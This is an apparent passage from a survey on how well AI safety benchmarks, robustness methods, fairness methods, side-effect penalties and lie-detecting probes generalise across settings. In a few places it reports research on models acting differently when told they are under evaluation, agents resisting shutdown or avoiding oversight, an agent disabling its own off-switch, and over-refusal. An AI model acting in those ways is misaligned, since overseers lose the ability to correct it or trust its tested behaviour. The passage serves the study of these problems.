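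P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the item separates models with abilities above and below that difficulty. Suppose an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model with ability 1 passes it 50% of the time, one with ability 2 passes 88% of the time, and one with ability 0 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the models with abilities 2 and 0 would pass 62% and 38% of the time, and the item would be much less useful for telling which model is better.

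The information an item gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item that a model passes half the time gives about thirteen times as much information as an equally discriminating item that it passes 98% of the time. This is also why InjecAgent contributed so little to the comparison of agents, since its cases were too easy for almost all of the models used to calculate W.

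Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations among the benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly, two explained 69%, and three explained 77% and fitted well. They named the three factors after the benchmarks that went together:

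- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which reward refusals of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers to harmless requests that merely look harmful, sits at the opposite end of this factor.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
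- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, which also contains harmful requests, and the medical benchmark Health-ORSC. Its correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two separately built tests of refusal, had a correlation of 0.89 across 134 models. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for over-refusal. For two rankings, Kendall's W equals (1 + r)/2, where r is their rank correlation. If the same correlations held for ranks, W would be about 0.95 for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but only about 0.15 for either of them with OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging safety scores is therefore risky. A model that refuses more of everything gains on several refusal benchmarks and loses on one over-refusal benchmark, so its average can rise while it becomes less useful.

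The benchmarks' names did not reliably predict how they grouped. Five of the eight are presented as tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, but only three of these fell under refusal strictness. The factors may partly reflect how researchers scored the answers. Language models judged the answers on all four benchmarks in the refusal factor, while both benchmarks in the contextual-harm factor used simple text matching. The two truthfulness benchmarks used other automatic scorers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks went together, and that their data do not clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

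Their results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. Both studies found evidence against a single safety ranking, and the item-response study also found that benchmarks can agree closely when they reward nearly the same behaviour. It had much better data for finding such agreement, with hundreds of items per benchmark and several refusal benchmarks.

Its range of models was also much wider, from one billion parameters to about a trillion. A wide range usually raises correlations, because even a crude test can separate very different models. The correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could be lower than 0.89 among the few leading models that a company might consider. Li and colleagues' eleven models included several of these leading systems, so small differences mattered more in their comparison.

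Ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to nearly reproduce the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This resembles the agreement within AgentDojo. A small part of a benchmark can predict a model's rank on the whole benchmark, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

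Rankings also depend on models behaving the same way during the test as they do elsewhere. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a system prompt saying they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the prompt applied to every item, estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 on the θ scale. On an item with discrimination 1, this would raise a 50% pass rate to about 84%. A check for unusual answer patterns caught only 35% of these runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of them. The researchers did not test models trained to evade such checks.

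### Agreement that comes from general capability

Two safety benchmarks may rank models similarly because both give higher scores to models that are better at understanding questions, whether or not those models are safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how much safety scores depend on general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

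They first collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on this component was its capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores among the 26 chat models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

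For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.82. Different capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues regarded anything below 0.4 as low. Two widely used tests of alignment with human preferences came out well above that:

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
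|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which language models grade conversations | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two answers | 0.62 | 0.62 |

MT-Bench scores correlated more strongly with general capability than capability benchmarks correlated with each other on average. A laboratory could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, without doing anything specifically for safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that tests like MT-Bench largely measure capability.

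Correlation with capability can raise measures of agreement such as W. If two safety benchmarks each correlate at 0.79 with capability and share nothing else, they will still correlate at about 0.62 with each other, which gives a W of about 0.81. A high W therefore does not show that the benchmarks agree about safety. To test whether they do, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability or remove the effect of capability statistically. The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did neither, so capability may account for part of the agreement they found.

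A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark is useless, however. More capable models may also receive more safety training, since large companies can afford both, and a correlation across models cannot separate their effects. Even a correlation of 0.79 leaves about 38% of the variation in ranks unexplained, and differences in safety training could produce some of it. The method is better at detecting benchmarks where a high score might come from capability alone. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

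More recent results on agents suggest that more capable models can also do worse on safety benchmarks. Li and colleagues report two such results in their survey, though they did not verify either independently. AgentMisalignment, a 2025 benchmark for behaviour such as avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown, found more misalignment on average in more capable agents. BAD-ACTS, also from 2025, found that larger models were often easier for a compromised agent to manipulate. Both results suggest that greater capability could raise a model in one safety ranking and lower it in another, which would reduce W even if every benchmark measured its own risk well. The *Safetywashing* analysis still needs to be repeated on current models, which are far more capable than the open models of 2024.

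### The same models in different scaffolds

A model's rank can change even when the benchmark stays the same. Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, software that breaks up tasks, calls tools or has the model check its own answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared scores with and without scaffolds. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. He tested six models on 2,617 items in four configurations and, after exclusions, analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses.

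The items came from tests of social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), correct refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy. Gringras added the sycophancy items in a later registration because the ones he first registered tested factual knowledge about AI. In the direct configuration, the model just answered the question. The ReAct scaffold let it alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could revise once. The map-reduce scaffold had the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results.

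On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within the margin of two percentage points that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. But these averages give little information about how the models rank. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for the five models with data on all four tests, with the scaffold figures calculated from the published changes.

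| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |

Opus 4.6 came first in every configuration. Llama 4 Maverick came last when it answered directly, tied for second with DeepSeek V3.2 under the multi-agent scaffold, and came second alone under map-reduce. Treating the four configurations as four rankings gives a W of a little over 0.5. This moderate agreement depends almost entirely on Opus 4.6, since W for the other four models is only 0.07. Many of the gaps among those four are only a point or two, so some of the changes in order are probably noise. Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software and asks for a replication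 with software built using another model.

The changes on individual tests were larger. Under map-reduce, the average score for resisting sycophancy rose by only 0.4 points. But Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reports that Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between them shrank from 38 points to about two. Gringras had predicted that no scaffold would change the TruthfulQA scores, but map-reduce lowered them by 19.3 points.

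Map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question, so the results don't necessarily show that it made the models less safe. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest with multiple choice and Opus 4.6 with open-ended questions. Part of this change could be due to scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

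Gringras also estimated that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The benchmark figure includes differences in difficulty that affect all models alike, so it doesn't measure how much the benchmarks disagree about which models are safer. If every model scored 30 points lower on sycophancy than on bias, the choice of benchmark would explain much of the variation, but both benchmarks would rank the models the same way.

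A better measure of whether rankings hold up is the generalizability coefficient, G. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains it as a comparison of two variances. One is the variance of the models' average scores over all the conditions of interest, and the other is the variance from anything that changes their relative standing, such as a benchmark that happens to favour one model:

G = σ²(models) / [σ²(models) + σ²(relative error)].

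G is also the squared correlation between the observed scores and the averages researchers would get across all those conditions. For a combined safety score over the four tests, Gringras estimated a G of 0.25, or a correlation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be completely unreliable or highly reliable. His earlier post had put G at exactly zero and claimed that no combined score from these data could be reliable. In the paper, he excludes 2,000 sycophancy answers that he had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro but that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. He now says only that the data cannot rule out a G of zero.

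Adding questions to the same four tests would not remove the error that comes from the choice of tests. If all of the relative error came from that choice and G were 0.25, raising G to 0.8 would take about 48 comparable benchmarks. If G were at the top of its confidence interval, the existing four would be enough.

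## Do methods that win on one dataset or environment win on others?

The choice of benchmark can affect which training method looks best, as well as which model looks safer. Researchers have checked this by running methods that did well in one setting in many others. Four such checks, from 2019 to 2021, covered image classifiers that resist tampering, image classifiers for unfamiliar kinds of pictures, fairness methods, and penalties for side effects.

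### Classifiers that resist one kind of change

A change that a person would hardly notice can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a program searches for small changes that cause mistakes and the classifier learns from the altered pictures. A common definition of "small" allows the program to alter every colour value in the picture by a tiny amount.

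Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested this defence on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier labelled 95.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none once faint changes were allowed. Adversarial training raised accuracy under faint changes to 71.0%. The researchers then allowed a second kind of change and scored each picture under whichever of the two did more harm. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the second kind was a larger change concentrated on fewer colour values, and to 8.7% when it was a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels.

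*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a general definition of this situation. Let N(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that a definition of "small" permits. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is

L_N(f) = E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with the maximum over all x′ in N(x),

which is the expected error when each input takes its worst permitted form. The classifier trains against a set S but later meets a larger set T that contains S. Its risk under T cannot be lower, because the maximum covers more options. The open question is how much higher it is. For Tramèr and Boneh's classifier, the error rate rose from 29.0% under faint changes to 83.6% with concentrated changes added, or 91.3% with rotations added.

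Transfer was much better in the other direction. A classifier trained only on concentrated changes still got 53.1% right when the test allowed both concentrated and faint ones. But one trained only on rotations and shifts got nothing right under faint changes.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. Their proof uses an artificial task in which the correct label is +1 or −1. One feature, x₀, usually equals the label. Each of d other features is a random number whose mean is a small amount η when the label is +1 and −η when it is −1. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. If a classifier uses only x₀, changing every feature by 0.06 doesn't affect its answer, but changing x₀ alone by 2 can turn +1 into −1. If a classifier instead adds up the 10,000 weak features, changing one of them by 2 hardly matters, because the sum averages 300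 when the label is +1. But shifting every feature by 0.06 turns that average into −300. They proved that every classifier for this task has an error rate of at least 50%, averaged over the two kinds of change, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

Results on photographs are less extreme than on this task. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR10 classifier on the more harmful of two changes to each picture, and it reached 61.1% accuracy against faint and concentrated changes together. The limit was 66.2%, the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested only on concentrated changes. A similar classifier reached 65.7% against faint changes and rotations, where the limit was 71.0%. Training on both kinds of change therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the second classifier's accuracy fell to 56.0% when the test mixed a partial rotation with a weaker faint change.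 The computation needed for this training also grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

Failures can also go unnoticed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against three kinds of change appeared to resist them until the researchers searched for harmful changes in another way and found that its accuracy was about 52%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly warned that a more thorough search could lower some of Tramèr and Boneh's figures.

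Developers can train a classifier only against the kinds of input changes they have thought of. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore built a test from changes that classifiers had not been trained on, including four new ones. The defences of the time provided little robustness to these changes. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes robustness as reliable performance under a variety of conditions, but still illustrates it with a narrower case, adversarial training that keeps each altered input within a fixed distance of the original.

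### Methods for unfamiliar domains

Many changes in data happen without an adversary. A classifier trained on photographs may have to label sketches, or one trained on one hospital's scans may be used at another. In domain generalization, researchers train a classifier on data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a domain it has not seen. By 2020 they had published dozens of methods for this, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings.

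*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight domain generalisation methods with plain training, which pools the data from all domains and minimises the average error. It tested every method on seven datasets, with 20 randomly chosen settings for each test domain, and repeated the whole procedure three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen domains for plain training and five of the special methods. Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in different styles, Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and DomainNet is a larger collection of pictures in different styles.

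| Method | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 67.0 |
| CORAL | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 69.0 | 48.9 | 39.6 | 67.1 |
| MMD | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 66.8 |
| IRM | 66.6 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 66.9 | 47.0 | 33.7 | 65.5 |

CORAL, which makes the network's internal features have the same mean and covariance in every domain, had the highest average, but beat plain training by only 0.2 points. Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures from different domains, was 1.5 points better than plain training on Office-Home and 1.6 points worse on DomainNet. Both differences are more than twice their standard error. Testing Mixup on only one of these datasets could have made it look better or worse than plain training, depending on the dataset.

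Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's plain training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, including PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credited this partly to a larger network and to data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the pictures). Some special methods might also improve with these changes, so the results don't refute the earlier papers. The comparison under equal conditions is stronger evidence because every method had the same advantages.

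Choosing the settings was unusually hard because a developer has no data from the future domain to tune on. This mattered a great deal for invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every domain. Colored MNIST was built to test IRM and contains digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label in the test domain. When the settings were chosen on data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%, both close to chance. Choosing them on the test domain raised the scores to 70.2% for IRM and 58.5% for plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this second comparison as a valid benchmark, since a developer would not have the test-domain data.

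Even with settings chosen on the test domain, IRM's advantage did not extend to the other six datasets, where it averaged 69.0% and plain training averaged 70.7%. The Colored MNIST result suggests that IRM can find the right features in a problem designed for it, if someone can recognise when it has succeeded.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility of better methods, because choosing settings on the test domain raised accuracy by about two points. They also asked whether the datasets were reasonable tests, since someone who wants to classify cartoons can collect and label a few. Later, *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) used the same software to compare a new method with 18 others. It reported that the published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published numbers, because they led to different settings. This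 could change the ranking of methods that are only a few tenths of a point apart.

### Fairness methods and the Adult dataset

Fairness research has relied heavily on one dataset, UCI Adult, which describes 48,842 people from a 1994 American census survey. Models use facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset.

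The $50,000 threshold was an unusual choice. In 1994, 24% of people in the survey population earned more than that, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A classifier can therefore be right about most Black people and women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard classifier was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas in other settings classifiers often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

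Ding and colleagues traced the dataset to its source, reconstructed it with the exact incomes, and moved the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000. At each threshold they applied three well-known methods:

- Learning fair representations (LFR) transforms the data before training.
- A second method adds a fairness constraint to the training itself.
- Threshold adjustment leaves the trained classifier alone but uses different cut-off scores for different groups.

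All three aimed at demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give the favourable prediction to the same share of each group. This reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000, close to the median income at the time of about $26,000, than when it was near $50,000. Papers that used only the standard task, with its $50,000 threshold, had therefore tested the methods where parity reduced accuracy relatively little. As the threshold rose, the method that constrained training also increasingly violated a second criterion, equal opportunity, while enforcing demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to identify the same share of actual high earners in each group.

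Part of this variation could come from tuning. Ding and colleagues chose LFR's settings at the $50,000 threshold and kept them at the other thresholds, so a developer who retuned LFR for each one might get better results.

They then built new datasets from a much larger census survey, covering all fifty states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. On the income task, LFR reduced the violation of demographic parity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Threshold adjustment lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others.

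They compared one classifier fitted to the whole country with a separate one fitted to each state. The gap in this table is the percentage of white people predicted to have a high income minus the same percentage for Black people.

| Method | National accuracy | National gap | State-by-state accuracy | State-by-state gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 81.7 | 17.7 | 82.8 | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7 | 16.6 | 79.4 | 14.0 |
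| Threshold adjustment | 79.2 | 0.3 | 80.2 | −0.6 |

LFR, a standard baseline, lost three points of accuracy nationally while narrowing the gap by about one point. Threshold adjustment nearly removed the gap and lost slightly less accuracy. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat it on these datasets. They reasoned that well-tuned classifiers were probably already close to the best possible accuracy, and an existing theorem shows that threshold adjustment is optimal for such classifiers.

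A classifier that satisfied demographic parity in one state often violated it in another, because its cut-off scores had been fitted to a different population. Ding and colleagues could not predict whether accuracy and fairness would rise or fall when a classifier was moved between states. Classifiers degraded much less over time than across states. Those trained on national data from 2014 were a little less accurate by 2018, but their fairness hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. Ding and colleagues listed the reason for this as an open question. All their data come from the United States.

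Researchers kept using the older Adult dataset. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), a study of methods that remove training data from a finished model, used it as one of three standard fairness datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still counted Adult among the most common tasks in the field and called the three most popular datasets a de facto benchmark. The paper included those three despite their known problems and added three of the new census tasks, so readers can compare the results with older work and see whether they hold on better data.

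### A penalty for side effects

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for preventing damage like the stuck box in *AI Safety Gridworlds* without a list of things to protect. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases the method on the observation that damage usually interferes with many goals at once. For example, a broken machine hinders everyone who wants to make something with it. An agent that remains able to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will therefore probably remain able to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

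AUP gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal i, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), which is the total reward it could expect, with later reward counting for less, if it took action a in state s and pursued goal i from then on. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then learns from the reward

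R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the ordinary reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the sum makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and one of them requires the box to be somewhere other than the corner. Pushing the box into the corner reduces that goal's value to 0, so the penalty is 10/20, or 0.5, before multiplying by λ. Pushing it sideways reduces the value only to 9.8, because the agent can still move the box back in a few extra steps, so the penalty is 0.01. This difference gives the agent a reason to take the longer route without a rule about boxes.

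Turner and colleagues made the auxiliary goals by assigning random rewards to the states of the environment, rather than choosing helpful ones. In the box environment, about five such goals were enough for the agent to avoid the corner. The researchers took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

They tested AUP in five small gridworlds, and two design choices proved important:

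- The penalty compares acting with doing nothing at the present step. A version that compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. A version that used the starting state stopped a pallet that it should have left alone.
- The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A version that counted only losses disabled its own off-switch, because staying switched on made it better able to achieve every goal.

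With both choices, AUP produced the best outcome in all five gridworlds, but this version had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. A simpler version that learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead failed the off-switch test, because most of the effect of disabling the switch came later.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, worried that results from small, handmade environments might amount to "safety by overfitting". Their alternative, SafeLife, is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come to life or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns earn it nothing, but they are fragile, and destroying one cell can set off a long chain of changes.

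A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they need. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The agent must not learn from this score, as with the hidden scores in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had to change AUP considerably for SafeLife. The gridworlds had dozens of states, so the agent could store a value for each one. SafeLife has billions, and an agent could not learn random rewards assigned to each of them in a reasonable time. The new version worked in three stages:

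1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
2. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this reward from different situations.
3. The agent learned its actual task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. If the penalty was too strong too early, the agent learned to do nothing.

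The comparison with doing nothing again extended only one step ahead, so the version used in SafeLife was closer to the one that had failed the off-switch test than to the one that had passed all five tests.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
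|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns with random growth nearby | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lost no reward in three of them. Its best result came on the easy building levels, the only task on which the researchers had tuned its settings. They used the same settings for the other three tasks, so those results are better evidence of transfer.

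They also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state, much like the distance penalty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In the removal task and the harder building task, it led to fewer side effects but less reward than AUP. When new cells appeared at random, the world changed whatever the agent did, and an agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. AUP did better because it compares acting with doing nothing, which accounts for changes the agent didn't cause.

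In the main experiments, each agent learned on eight generated levels, and the researchers measured its side effects on those same eight. The results show that retraining with AUP works on several tasks, but not that a trained agent avoids side effects on a new level. Another experiment came closer to testing this by giving the agent a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but AUP still caused fewer than PPO at every setting tried. In the same set of experiments, AUP with its standard settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO on the easy building task, instead of 28%. Turner and colleagues' data suggest that the result depends on which levels the program happens to generate.

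Some of what they had learned in the gridworlds did not carry over to SafeLife. Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well and more than two worked poorly. They suspected that one goal could stand in for many because the values of different goals are strongly correlated, but they could not explain why additional goals did harm. As in the gridworlds, too strong a penalty stopped the agent from completing its task, and with λ well above 0.5 it no longer moved. Wainwright and Eckersley pointed out that such inaction can itself be dangerous, for example if an agent driving a car takes its hands off the wheel.

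Researchers have since borrowed parts of AUP for other systems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the step-by-step comparison with doing nothing but penalises only negative effects. The off-switch result from the gridworlds is a reason to test that change carefully. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also subtracts a weighted penalty from the outcome, based on the rate of harm relative to a reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary values with scores from other evaluators and adjusting λ as the agent works.

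Agents that avoid penalties by doing nothing remain a problem in current work. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty but no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every run. *RLVP* recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and adding credit for compliant behaviour. Even with a task reward, λ must be set carefully, because AUP's agents had one and still did nothing when the penalty was too strong.

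Other recent work directly judges whether an agent's action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) scores the tool calls of language-model agents this way. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one whose effects can only be compensated for loses part of it, and an irreversible one scores zero. Some actions are reversible only under a condition, and they score zero if the condition does not hold. For example, deleting a database would be reversible only if it had a separate backup. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also connects its work on tool-using agents to earlier research on side effects and reversibility. It trains agents on examples of actions they must not take. In new tasks where the intended contact was ambiguous, none of its trained variants learned to ask which one the user meant. These projects use different measures from AUP, so they provide little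 evidence about whether AUP would work for language-model agents.

### What survived the wider tests

AUP kept more of its original benefit than most of the other methods. It reduced side effects in all four SafeLife tasks, leaving between 28% and 75% of them (mean 51%, standard deviation about 22 percentage points). Some of that variation is chance. A developer applying AUP to a fifth task could reasonably expect a reduction but would have little idea of its size.

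Methods designed for new domains kept the least of their advantage, since plain training with the same tuning did about as well on average. Ordinary good practices, such as larger networks and data augmentation, did carry over to new domains. Adversarial training kept its benefit against the kind of change used in training but lost most of it when a second kind was also possible, though the remaining 16.4% was still better than the ordinary classifier's zero.

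The fairness results depend on whether researchers refit the method in the new setting or reuse the finished classifier. Threshold adjustment worked well when researchers refitted it to each state's data, but a classifier adjusted for one state could be unfair in another. The SafeLife results are mostly about refitting, because Turner and colleagues trained new agents for each task. The adversarial training results come from a harder test, in which researchers applied a finished classifier to changes it had not trained on. A company that retrains its system for every customer can rely on evidence about refitted methods, but one that sells the same finished system to everyone needs evidence that the system works in places where nobody has adjusted it.

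In several cases, an assumption behind the method indicated where it would fail. The simple SafeLife penalty assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, and it failed when cells appeared at random. Adjusted cut-off scores assume that the new population resembles the one used to set them, which held better from 2014 data to 2018 data than from one state to another. The assumptions behind the domain generalization methods were harder to use this way, because each method relies on something staying the same across domains, and as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, nobody can check this before seeing the new domain.

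## Do detectors of falsehood and deception work beyond the data they were built on?

Developers build a lie detector for language models on answers they have already labelled as honest or deceptive, then use it on answers whose honesty nobody knows. The detector has to work on these new answers without adjustment, so evidence that a method works after retraining is little help. Most of the detectors that researchers have tested are probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers its network computes while processing text) as input.

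### Building a probe

1. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as true and false statements, or honest and deceptive answers.
2. They run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer of the network. This gives a long list of numbers, h, for each token (a word or part of a word). Some researchers use only the last token, while others average over the whole answer.
3. They fit a linear classifier, P(lie) = σ(w·h + b), where w gives each activation a weight and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Fitting adjusts w and b until lies tend to score high and honest answers low.
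4. They choose a threshold above which an answer counts as a lie. One common choice flags 1% of ordinary answers, which are presumably honest.

Studies of these detectors often report AUROC or balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer as a lie.

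Fitting a probe favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature has to do with lying. Suppose the training data contains only statements without negation, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). A probe could separate the true statements from the false ones by how well the words go together. But the words go together just as well in "Tripoli is not a city in Libya", so the probe would label that false statement true. It would mislabel every other negated statement for the same reason.

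### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that they had found a representation of truth that didn't depend on the topic. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and got similar results, with accuracies between 69% and 97%.

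Five of six probes did worse than guessing when tested on negated statements. A probe on the model's last layer classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly, but only 40.8% of negated ones. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 55.5% when they were negated. Adding the original facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

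Another early method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns and colleagues published it in 2022. It pairs each statement x⁺ with its negation x⁻ and looks for a probe p that minimises

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second term keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, although the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly. On the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation.

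Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve this problem. Consistency alone cannot single out truth. The probabilities that a statement is true and that it is not true add up to 1, but the same holds for "true and commonly believed". Labels don't guarantee that a detector picks out truth either, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is not in dispute, and most of those are also commonly believed, found in textbooks and easy to verify.

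### From false statements to deceptive intent

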